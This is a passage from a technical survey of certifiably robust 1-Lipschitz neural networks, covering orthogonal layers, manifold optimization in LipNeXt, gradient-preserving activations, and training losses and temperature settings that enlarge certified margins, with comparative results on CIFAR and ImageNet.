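Each training step prepares the weights once per batch of images, so this computation takes a smaller share of the time when the batch is large. However, it grows with the cube of the number of channels for every design in the table except CPL. AOL is a sensible choice if memory is short. Cayley layers suit fully connected networks and small images, where there are few matrices to invert. Block reflectors suit deeper convolutional networks. SOC is a poor fit for a controller that must respond quickly, because it repeats the convolution for every term of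 the series even after training.

The choice of layer may affect computation more than accuracy. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, seven kinds of layer had CRA within two percentage points of one another on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

### Optimization on the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, the billion-parameter design of Hu and colleagues, starts with orthogonal weight matrices and keeps them orthogonal at each update, so it needs no conversion formula. Orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a smooth curved surface inside the space of all matrices.

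An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and leaves this surface. LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient that points away from it. If X is the weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss, the projected gradient is

G − X · ½(XᵀG + GᵀX).

The optimizer then has to follow the curve of the surface. Multiplying the projected gradient by Xᵀ gives a skew-symmetric matrix A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), and the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal. The update is therefore

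X_new = X · exp(−ηA),

where η is the learning rate, up to a constant factor. LipNeXt combines this with Adam, a standard optimizer that averages recent gradients and adapts the size of each step.

#### Approximating the exponential

The matrix exponential is the infinite sum I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …, and computing it in full for every layer at every step would be too slow. Hu and colleagues observe that large networks train with small learning rates, so S is usually tiny and a few terms are enough. They measure the size of S by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this is below 0.05, they stop at the squared term; below 0.25, at the cubed term; and below 1, at the fourth power. They use the full exponential only for larger steps. This scheme adds at most five matrix multiplications to an update.

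SOC also truncates an exponential, but its exponent contains all of the layer's weights and does not shrink with the learning rate, so it needs more terms for the same precision.

Truncating the series leaves a small error. With the shortest series, an update just below the 0.05 threshold can stretch a vector by up to about two parts in ten million, and 10,000 such steps could add 0.2% to the Lipschitz constant of a single matrix. At the end of each pass through the training data, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ, which resets every singular value to 1.

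The optimizer also averages over recent steps to stabilize training. Every few steps, it returns to an earlier matrix and applies half of the combined updates since then. It doesn't average the matrices directly because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. Removing either the averaging or the periodic correction lowered CRA on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

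#### Shifts instead of convolutions

This kind of optimization works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine information from neighboring pixels. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image. A kernel with more entries adds shifted copies of the image, and for some images these copies reinforce or cancel one another. Their theorem sets no limit on kernel size, but it needs one, because the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length on a circular row of four pixels. The conclusion holds for the small kernels in common use.

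A LipNeXt block contains no convolutions. It adds a learned value to each position, so that later layers can distinguish positions, and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ. Finally, it applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation function. The shifts wrap around at the edges, because filling the gaps with zeros would shorten the activation vector. Without any shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also reduced it, to 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about position.

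These operations use only real numbers and work in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format. Block reflector convolutions need complex numbers, which current training software handles less efficiently. A Leino-type network that used power iteration occasionally overflowed in bfloat16. On machines with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a block reflector network with 86 million.

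Manifold optimization is attractive for very large networks when the designer can choose the architecture. The LipNeXt optimizer handles only square matrices, so it cannot simply replace the optimizer of an existing convolutional network. Its low-precision arithmetic also makes the true Lipschitz constant depend on rounding throughout training, a concern that Brau and colleagues raise.

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, their central component. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that it computes from the same input, so its rate of change can grow without limit as the input grows, and it has no global Lipschitz constant. Modified attention layers that replace the dot products with distances or bounded similarities do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

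### Activation functions that preserve the gradient

Activation functions can reduce the whole network's slope below 1 even when the layers between them are orthogonal. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is 0 for negative inputs. As the gradient passes backward through the layers during training, it loses every component that belongs to an inactive neuron. If half of its squared length disappears at each layer, only about 3% of its length is left after ten layers. The scores then change much more slowly than the constant of 1 allows, which makes the certified radii too small.

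The absolute value function shows the problem in one dimension. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has a spectral norm of √2. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs and also has a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, although the slope of |x| is never more than 1. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin. Cem Anil and co-workers proved in 2019 that no ordinary stack of norm-limited ReLU layers can represent the absolute value exactly while preserving the gradient.

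"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" proposed GroupSort, which divides the neurons in a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (0.3, 1.2) into (1.2, 0.3). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's norm. MaxMin can also represent |x| exactly using two linear layers of norm 1. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|.

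Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof applies to limits in the l-infinity norm and does not carry over directly to the l2 norm, which most of these networks use.

The case against ReLU is narrower than it first appeared. In 2025 Davide Murari and co-workers proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. The residual connection lets a CPL layer with one input, a weight of 1 and no offset compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The proof covers what such networks can represent, and other activations may still work better in training. Prach and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that placing MaxMin between CPL or SLL layers improved performance,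 even though those layers already contain ReLU.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This also preserves the length of the gradient and runs quickly on graphics processors. Taking the absolute value of half of the channels is equivalent to applying MaxMin with a rotation before and after it, so the two have the same expressive power.

### Layers for the l-infinity norm

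An orthogonal layer does not increase Euclidean length, but it can increase the largest coordinate. For example, rotating the vector (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives a vector with one coordinate of 1.41 and one of 0. In the l-infinity norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Keeping every such sum at or below 1 is easy, but it forces the layer to shrink even simple comparisons. Computing x₁ − x₂ requires a row sum of 2, so the layer has to halve the difference.

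SortNet, the architecture that *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proposes, avoids this by putting the comparison into the neuron. A neuron with input vector x computes

wᵀ · sort(|x + b|), with |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

Each neuron has its own offset vector b and weight vector w. It adds b to the input, takes the absolute value of every coordinate, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and sums them using the weights in w.

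To see why the neuron is 1-Lipschitz, suppose that every input coordinate changes by at most r. Adding b does not affect these changes, and taking absolute values cannot enlarge them. Sorting also keeps each change within r. At least k values were originally as large as the k-th largest, and each has fallen by at most r, so the new k-th largest value is at most r lower. The same argument in reverse shows that it is at most r higher. Because the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the weighted sum also changes by at most r. This holds for every neuron in a layer, so the layer, and any stack of such layers, has an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1.

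For example, take x = (0.2, −0.7, 0.4), b = (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) and w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The absolute values of the entries of x + b are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The neuron applies the weights to these values from largest to smallest, so the output is 0.5·0.9 + 0.3·0.5 + 0.2·0.3 = 0.66. If every input coordinate changes by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.56 and 0.76. With w = (1, 0, 0), the neuron returns the largest absolute value, which is the l-infinity distance between x and −b.

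Sorting is slow because every neuron has different offsets and needs its own sort. To avoid sorting, the SortNet training method fixes the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Training can then set each absolute value to zero with probability ρ and take the largest that remains. This gives the correct weighted sum on average, because the largest value survives with probability 1 − ρ, the second largest determines the result with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on.

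### Training directly against the product bound

Kuang and colleagues minimize the training loss subject to a limit on the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, without making any matrix orthogonal. Their multiplier method adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and adjusts the penalty's strength as training proceeds. This approach challenges the belief behind orthogonal layers, that the product bound is too loose to use unless the architecture forces it to be tight.

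A penalty on the product depends only on the largest singular value of each matrix. The smaller ones can grow to the same size without increasing the penalty, so training may bring the matrices close to multiples of orthogonal ones. In the simple case of a stack of square linear layers that has to reproduce its input, the product bound reaches its minimum of 1 only if every matrix is exactly a multiple of an orthogonal matrix.

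They combine this with an activation function that turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes of the pair are −sin x and cos x, whose squares sum to 1, so no neuron can become inactive. The pair also removes the need for offsets inside the activation, which can prevent the product bound from accounting for cancellations. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero, but a network that computes the two terms separately and adds them has a product bound of 2. With the pair, the terms become sin x and −sin x, so their weights cancel and the bound falls to zero. Each neuron also has a learned scale, which changes the function without changing the bound.

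Kuang and colleagues compared their method with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL layers under the same Lipschitz limits. In classification, it reached a lower cross-entropy at most of the limits they tested. They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with the constraint that distances in a learned norm must not grow. Their method had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of compression, 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, a standard linear method.

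An earlier version of the work used a plain penalty on the product and measured how tight the bound became on MNIST. Without the penalty, the bound was 187, and a search for steep places showed that the true constant was at least 59. With the penalty, the bound was 5.69 and the true constant at least 5.18, so the bound was at most 10% too high. Test error fell from 1.70% to 1.41%, and error under an attack of l2 size 0.5 fell from 13.0% to 4.9%.

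Much of the looseness in ordinary networks therefore seems to arise because training does not reward a tight bound. The sine and cosine activation may not be essential, since in the earlier experiments with deeper networks most of the benefit came from optimizing the bound, and the absolute value often gave a tighter bound and a better fit. The classification results come from MNIST and measure training loss instead of CRA, so they do not establish that the method would beat orthogonal layers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. However, the method is easy to try, and the certificates remain valid even if training misses its target, because the final product can be computed accurately enough to divide by.

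## Choosing a loss that enlarges the margin

Once the Lipschitz constant is fixed, an input's certified radius depends only on its margin. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge every margin at once by scaling up its scores, so larger margins on some inputs can come at the expense of others. Brau and colleagues describe training losses as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget".

The gradient of a loss shows how much each input influences training. The push on an input is the rate at which its loss falls as its margin increases. Each weight update follows the average gradient over a batch, so an input with a push of 0.8 has roughly twice the influence of one with a push of 0.4.

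### Why cross-entropy falls short

Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. Its gradient raises the correct score with strength 1 − p_y and lowers each competing score with a strength equal to that class's probability. With only two classes, everything depends on the margin M:

loss = log(1 + e^(−M)), push = 1/(1 + e^M).

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at the decision boundary, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. There, the loss is also about 0.007, so a larger margin can barely reduce it. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) treats this as the main defect of cross-entropy for 1-Lipschitz networks, because training stops enlarging the margin once the loss is small, even if the network could learn a larger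 one.

This is only part of the explanation, because margins in 1-Lipschitz networks are often too small for the push to vanish. Lai and colleagues found no training image with a margin above 2.0 in the networks they examined. With two classes, the push at a margin of 2.0 is still about a quarter of its value on the boundary.

Cross-entropy also has no target radius. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, certifying an input at an l2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of √2 · 36/255, or about 0.20. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.48 for an input with a margin of 0.1 and 0.43 for an input with a margin of 0.3. These are almost equal, although only the first input still lacks a certificate at that radius.

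Fazlyab and colleagues show that the margin is at least the negative of the cross-entropy, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the margin. But cross-entropy is never negative, so this bound never exceeds zero and can't guarantee the positive margin that a certificate needs.

### Losses with a target margin

#### Hinge loss

An input counts toward CRA at radius ε if its margin exceeds √2·L·ε. The hinge loss penalizes any shortfall from this value:

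loss = max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

The hinge loss has a gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to the margin when the margin is below the required value, and 0 when it is above. Below that value, the gradient pushes the correct class's score up and the runner-up's score down with equal strength, and it doesn't push on any other score. A third class almost level with the runner-up is therefore not pushed down until it becomes the runner-up.

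The hinge loss acts only on inputs that lack a certificate, which suits a single fixed radius. However, it pushes all of these inputs equally, so a mislabeled image with a margin of −3 gets the same push as an image at 0.19 that is about to pass. The loss is also zero beyond the target, so many margins may settle just above 0.20. New inputs often have somewhat smaller margins than training inputs, so some of them will fall below the target.

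#### Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature

Cross-entropy can have a target too. The usual method subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t before the softmax. Brau and colleagues credit the offset to Tsuzuku and colleagues and the temperature to Prach and Lampert. With two classes, the loss is

loss = t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)), push = 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)).

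With more classes, the gradient has the same form as for plain cross-entropy, but the probabilities are computed from the shifted and divided scores. Multiplying the loss by t keeps the magnitude of the gradient for each score between 0 and 1 at any temperature.

The push is 0.5 when the margin equals the offset m. As the temperature t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss with target m, so offset cross-entropy is a smoothed hinge. With an offset of 0.20 and a temperature of 0.1, the push is 0.98 at a margin of −0.2, 0.73 at 0.1, 0.27 at 0.3 and practically zero at 2.0. Raising the temperature to 0.75 changes these values to 0.63, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.08, so a larger share of the push goes to inputs that have already passed the target.

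This smoothing corrects two weaknesses of the hinge loss. Inputs with margins slightly above the target still contribute to the gradient, so their margins keep growing past it, and every competing output with a score near the top also affects the gradient. However, the smoothing adds two settings that affect the balance between clean accuracy and CRA.

A typical offset is √2·L·ε, which is constant in a 1-Lipschitz network. If training computes L from the weights and differentiates it, gradient descent also lowers L, most strongly for inputs whose margins are far below the offset.

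#### An extra class for uncertified inputs

GloRo, the loss behind the globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues, turns certification into a classification problem. It adds an extra class to the output, with the score

f_⊥ = (second-highest score) + √2·L·ε.

Training then applies plain cross-entropy to the enlarged list of scores. The extra class has the highest score exactly when the margin is too small for a certificate at radius ε. A deployed network can therefore return the extra class instead of an uncertified answer.

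If the network classifies an input correctly, the extra class's score rises and falls with the runner-up's. The gradient raises the correct score with strength 1 − p_y and lowers the runner-up's score with strength equal to the sum of the runner-up's and the extra class's probabilities. It also lowers L with strength √2·ε times the extra class's probability. With two classes and a required margin of 0.20, the gradient raises the correct score with strength 0.67 at a margin of 0.1. At a margin of 2.0, the strength is 0.23, about twice that of plain cross-entropy.

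GloRo can push less on misclassified inputs than on correctly classified ones, whereas the hinge loss does not distinguish between them. If the correct class comes second, raising its score also raises the score of the extra class, which partly cancels the benefit. In the same example, the push is only 0.35 at a margin of −0.2, and it jumps from 0.31 to 0.69 when the input crosses the decision boundary to the correct side.

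#### A separate offset for each competitor

A uniform offset demands the same lead over every class, including those far behind. Kai Hu and co-workers introduced EMMA in 2023 to adapt the offset to the competitors of each input. Its general form is

loss = −log( e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + Σ e^(f_j + m_j)) ), with j ranging over every class except y,

where m_j is the offset for competitor j. According to Brau and colleagues, the offsets depend on the current runner-up, so that the loss demands the large radius against the class that is actually close.

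Gradient descent lowers each competing score f_j in proportion to e^(f_j + m_j), where m_j is the offset added to that score. A uniform offset multiplies every competitor's weight by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. Adding an offset only to the runner-up's score increases its weight relative to the others, by a factor of about four at a radius of 1, where the required margin is 1.41. This matters most on datasets with hundreds of classes, where distant competitors can together account for much of the total reduction in scores.

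EMMA is also useful when the Lipschitz constant isn't fixed. The offset ε·L_yj is the margin required between classes y and j, and backpropagating through this offset during training lowers L_yj. Lai and colleagues use EMMA this way in networks whose first layer has no built-in limit on its Lipschitz constant.

### Losses that reward a larger radius

#### Certificate regularization

Singla and colleagues keep the cross-entropy and subtract a multiple of the certified radius:

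loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M/√2).

The extra term adds a constant γ/√2 to the gradient that increases the margin, but only for correctly classified inputs. An earlier version of the loss subtracted M/√2 for every input, but the misclassified inputs then dominated training and the certificates for correctly classified inputs stayed small.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight networks of 5 to 40 layers. The complete method also included a new activation function, a generalization of MaxMin, so the effect of the loss has to be judged by comparing runs with and without the extra term. At a radius of 108/255, the term raised CRA by 4.3 to 5.1 percentage points. At 36/255, the gain was about one point or less. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain at 108/255 was 0.7 to 1.7 points. The paper gives γ as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it is unclear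 which value produced these results.

The larger gain at the larger radius is consistent with the gradient of the added term, which never vanishes and so keeps increasing the margin on inputs that have already passed the smaller target.

Lai and colleagues object that the push is discontinuous because the extra term switches on abruptly at a margin of zero. With γ = 0.5, the two-class push jumps there from 0.50 to 0.85. They also argue that confident inputs dominate training because the gradient with respect to p_y grows without limit as p_y approaches 1. This overstates the problem, since the weights affect the loss through the scores, and the gradient with respect to the scores stays constant. The gradient with respect to p_y grows only because the same change in the margin produces a smaller and smaller change in p_y as p_y nears 1. Confident inputs do, however, take a growing share of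 the total push as its cross-entropy part fades.

#### Certified radius maximization

Fazlyab and colleagues work with networks that have no built-in limit, so their loss has to control the Lipschitz constant as well as the margin. It rewards the pairwise radius, the smallest value of r_j = (f_y − f_j)/L_yj over all competitors j. Because a minimum responds to only one competitor at a time, they replace it with a smooth lower bound:

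R_soft = −(1/s) · log Σ e^(−s·r_j), with j ranging over every class except y.

A larger s brings R_soft closer to the true minimum. The full loss is

loss = cross-entropy − λ·R_soft

for inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at most r₀. All other inputs get only the cross-entropy.

The gradient of the radius term gives each competitor j a share w_j proportional to e^(−s·r_j), so the classes that could overtake class y under the smallest perturbation get the most weight. For each competitor, it raises the gap f_y − f_j with strength λ·w_j/L_yj and lowers the constant L_yj with strength λ·w_j·r_j/L_yj. A 1% larger gap and a 1% smaller constant have nearly the same effect on r_j, so training can use whichever is easier.

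In the earlier example with scores of 1.9, 1.2 and 1.0, the third class limited the certificate because its radius of 0.45 was smaller than the runner-up's 0.50. With s = 5, the radius term gives the third class 56% of the weight, while cross-entropy gives it 45% of the downward push. In practice, lowering the constant "along vulnerable directions" means putting more weight on the class with the smallest radius.

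The loss needs pairwise constants that are both reasonably tight and differentiable. Fazlyab and colleagues compute them with a method called LipLT, which splits ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first part is linear, so the weight matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together before taking the norm. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

L ≤ ½·‖W₁W₀‖ + ½·‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖.

With a ReLU between the two layers from the earlier example, which undo each other, the product bound is 4 and the LipLT bound is 2.5. On the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the average pairwise constant was 11.3. It would have been 23.4 if derived from a single LipLT bound for the whole network, and about 140 if derived from the plain product bound.

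For a CIFAR-10 target of 36/255, or 0.141, they set the cutoff r₀ to 0.2, which leaves some reserve above the target. Varying it had clear effects:

| Cutoff r₀ | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75.7% | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.3 | 71.4% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.8% | 61.0% |

Rewarding radii far above the target therefore lowered both figures. The results were even more sensitive to the weight λ. The CRA was 64.2% at λ = 15 and 59.7% at λ = 50. At λ = 5 the network certified nothing, although its clean accuracy was 82.9% and it classified 73.6% of the images correctly under a gradient-based attack. With so little weight on the radius term, the Lipschitz bound evidently grew too large for any certificate. Training also needed a short warm-up of about ten passes through the CIFAR-10 data with plain cross-entropy, but too long a warm-up could prevent robust training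 altogether.

On the same CIFAR-10 architecture, GloRo had reached a CRA of 58.4% and a clean accuracy of 77.0%. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, certified radius maximization reached a CRA of 63.4%, against 50.1% for GloRo. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the newer method also used tighter Lipschitz bounds. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, certified radius maximization did worse than GloRo, at 18.0% against 22.4%. The number of class pairs rises from 45 with ten classes to 19,900 with 200, and Fazlyab and colleagues used a looser bound for the last layer that needs less computation, which may account for some of the difference.

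### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues argue that a bounded network lacks the capacity to give every input a large margin, so training should stop spending effort on inputs that already have one. Their logit annealing loss multiplies offset cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable:

loss = −T·(1 − p_y)^β · log p_y,

where p_y comes from the softmax after subtracting an offset ξ from the correct score and dividing all the scores by the temperature T. The factor comes from the focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and co-workers developed for object detection in 2017. With β = 0, the result is ordinary offset cross-entropy.

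The standard settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p_y)^β is then 0.59 when p_y is 0.1, 0.03 when p_y is 0.5, and 0.00001 when p_y is 0.9. The gradient raises the correct score with strength

(1 − p_y)^β · [(1 − p_y) + β·p_y·log(1/p_y)].

With two classes, this push is strongest at a margin of about −0.2 and falls to half its peak at about 1.1. It fades at a much smaller margin than the push of offset cross-entropy, which is still 0.5 at a margin of 2.0 with the same offset and temperature.

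### Four inputs under each loss

The table shows how the losses treat four inputs at an l2 target of 36/255, with L = 1 and two classes. The required margin is 0.20. Certificate regularization uses γ = 0.5, and logit annealing uses its standard settings.

| Margin | Status at 36/255 | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
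| −0.2 | Misclassified | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | Correct, not certified | 0.48 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.3 | Certified | 0.43 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| 2.0 | Certified | 0.12 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

Only the proportions within each column matter, because a different learning rate can compensate for the overall size of the push.

The hinge loss splits the training signal equally between the two inputs that lack a certificate. Certificate regularization directs more of the signal to the two correctly classified inputs with small margins, but it also directs 18% to the input at 2.0, whose certified radius is already ten times the target. That input receives 8% under plain cross-entropy and 2% under logit annealing.

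Logit annealing treats the first three inputs almost equally. It keeps pushing the input at 0.3 because the offset of 2 is ten times the margin that the target requires. The loss therefore encourages moderate margins on as many inputs as possible, which also helps at larger radii, rather than acting as a sharper version of the hinge at 36/255. With more classes, p_y is lower at any given margin, so the push from both cross-entropy and annealing fades at larger margins than in the table.

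### Experiments with logit annealing

Lai and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with three losses and compared the distributions of their certified radii.

| Loss | Median certified radius | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 |

The medians evidently cover only correctly classified images, because networks of this kind misclassify about half of the CIFAR-100 test set. Certificate regularization raised the median by 7% and the variance by 37%, so much of its effect was to enlarge radii that were already large. Logit annealing raised the median by 10% and the variance by only 9%, and this difference between the methods is expected from the gradients.

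A more direct comparison replaced certificate regularization with logit annealing in small CIFAR-100 networks, across three kinds of orthogonal layer and three widths. CRA improved by 0 to 1.1 points at 36/255 and changed by −0.1 to +0.7 points at 108/255. Annealing was usually better, but only slightly.

On ImageNet, the researchers added their three changes to an existing network one at a time.

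| Network | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing network | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| With logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| With a new pooling layer as well | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| With block reflector layers as well | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

The loss accounted for 1.8 of the 2.7 points gained at 108/255 and slightly improved clean accuracy. Of the three changes, it raised CRA the most at every radius, although the order in which they were added may have affected how much each appeared to contribute.

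The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. In the medium-sized block reflector network, annealing raised CRA at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7% but lowered it at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. In the large network, CRA at 108/255 fell from 43.0% to 42.5%. These runs combined annealing with EMMA, so the losses may have interacted. In two other CIFAR-10 experiments, annealing raised CRA at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% in a small network that had previously used plain cross-entropy, and from 53.1% to 54.2% in a larger network that also trained on four million generated images.

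Strong annealing probably explains the losses at 108/255. In a test on a small CIFAR-100 network, raising β from 1 to 7 steadily lowered CRA at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%, while CRA at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%. Strong annealing puts less weight on inputs with large margins, which are the ones that count toward CRA at large radii.

The same test raises doubts about how much the annealing itself contributes. A similar small network trained with plain cross-entropy had a CRA of 34.1% at 36/255 and 14.4% at 108/255. With β = 1, the weakest annealing tested, the new loss achieved nearly all of the gain at 36/255 and the largest gain at 108/255. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy may therefore come from the offset and temperature. A run with β = 0 would have settled the question, but the test didn't include one.

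### Which loss to use

For a 1-Lipschitz network that has to meet one stated radius, cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature is a sensible default. It sets an explicit target margin, leaves some extra margin above it, and becomes almost identical to the hinge loss at low temperatures. The hinge loss is a good choice if inputs whose margin exceeds the target should have no influence on training, and it applies equally well to a policy's action margin.

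If the architecture doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant, the loss has to. Certified radius maximization is attractive for about ten classes, where computing all the pairwise constants is feasible, but its weight λ needs careful tuning. With hundreds of classes, GloRo and EMMA are more practical. EMMA concentrates on close competitors, and GloRo has a built-in way to reject uncertified inputs.

Logit annealing has the best evidence on large, difficult datasets such as ImageNet, where it improved CRA at every radius tested. If large radii matter most, starting with β = 1 would be safer than the standard β = 5, because the two-class push at a margin of 2.0 is then 0.42 instead of 0.07. Certificate regularization is a simple alternative for large radii if losing about one point of clean accuracy is acceptable.

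## Deciding how much margin to ask for

The values chosen for the offset and temperature in cross-entropy often affect the result more than the choice of loss does. Raising the temperature generally lowers clean accuracy and enlarges certified radii, but setting it too high reduces both.

### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant are one control

The loss uses the scores only after dividing them by the temperature t. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the divided scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/t. Training a 1-Lipschitz network at a temperature of 0.25 is therefore the same problem as training a network with a Lipschitz limit of 4 at a temperature of 1. The offset must also be divided by t, so an offset of 0.2 in the first network corresponds to 0.8 in the second.

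Rescaling the scores leaves the set of possible decision boundaries unchanged, but it changes which of them has the lowest loss. Suppose a two-class classifier gets one input wrong with a margin of −0.2 and another right with a margin of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, cross-entropy gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the error contributes only slightly more to the training signal than the correct answer. At a temperature of 1/32, the weights are 0.998 and 0.002, so nearly all the training signal comes from the error.

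Chiron and colleagues measured the effect by training the same CIFAR-10 architecture under different Lipschitz limits. The table adds the equivalent temperature for a 1-Lipschitz network.

| Lipschitz limit | Equivalent temperature | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 0.063 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
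| 32 | 0.031 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 0.008 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 improved all three figures, so the default was a bad setting at these radii. Below 0.25, accuracy and robustness trade off, and the trade-off gets steeper as the temperature falls. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 increased clean accuracy by 7.3 points and reduced CRA by 14.9, while raising it from 32 to 128 increased clean accuracy by only 1.8 points and reduced CRA by 30.

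The equivalence holds only if the Lipschitz constant is fixed. Losch and colleagues varied the temperature in GloRo, where the constant can change, and found little or no effect on accuracy because the weights grew or shrank to compensate.

### Why 1-Lipschitz networks seemed inaccurate

*Pay attention to your loss* argues that a Lipschitz limit doesn't reduce the accuracy a network can reach, although many researchers believed it did by making the network less expressive. Every ordinary feed-forward network has some finite Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody knows its value. Dividing the network's scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decision on every input, so it has the same accuracy and the same robust radii.

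The argument shows that an equally accurate 1-Lipschitz function exists, but a particular architecture might still fail to learn it. In one experiment that addresses this, a 1-Lipschitz network learned a boundary in the shape of a Koch snowflake, a jagged, nearly fractal curve. In another, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network had to memorize the label of each image. These results are good evidence that such networks can fit difficult boundaries, but they don't show how well the networks classify new images.

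*Pay attention to your loss* attributes part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default temperature. It multiplies the scores by a parameter τ, which is the inverse of the temperature t used here (τ = 1/t). Common software leaves τ at 1, and raising it improves accuracy. After tuning the loss, the researchers reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network that had no residual connections, batch normalization or dropout. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) use the same convention for an object detector. They apply τ only to the part of the loss that classifies objects, not the part that positions the boxes, and find that this one parameter controls the detector's trade-off.

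In a toy problem with two classes, each class has a large cluster with 90% of its inputs and a small cluster with the other 10%. At a low temperature, the best 1-Lipschitz function fits all four clusters. At a high temperature, it treats the small clusters as noise, because bending the score to fit them would reduce the margins of the large ones.

Without a Lipschitz limit, training drifts toward the opposite extreme, because the cross-entropy approaches zero only if the Lipschitz constant grows without bound. This growth is equivalent to steadily lowering the temperature. In an MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of an ordinary network's weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

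### Maximizing the average margin

At a very high temperature, the divided scores are close to zero, where the logistic curve is almost straight. For a binary classifier with one score f and labels y of +1 or −1,

t · log(1 + e^(−y·f/t)) ≈ t · log 2 − y·f/2.

Minimizing this loss means maximizing the average of y·f. In a 1-Lipschitz network, y·f is the certified radius if the input is correctly classified and the negative of that radius if it is not. *Pay attention to your loss* calls this average the "mean certifiable robustness".

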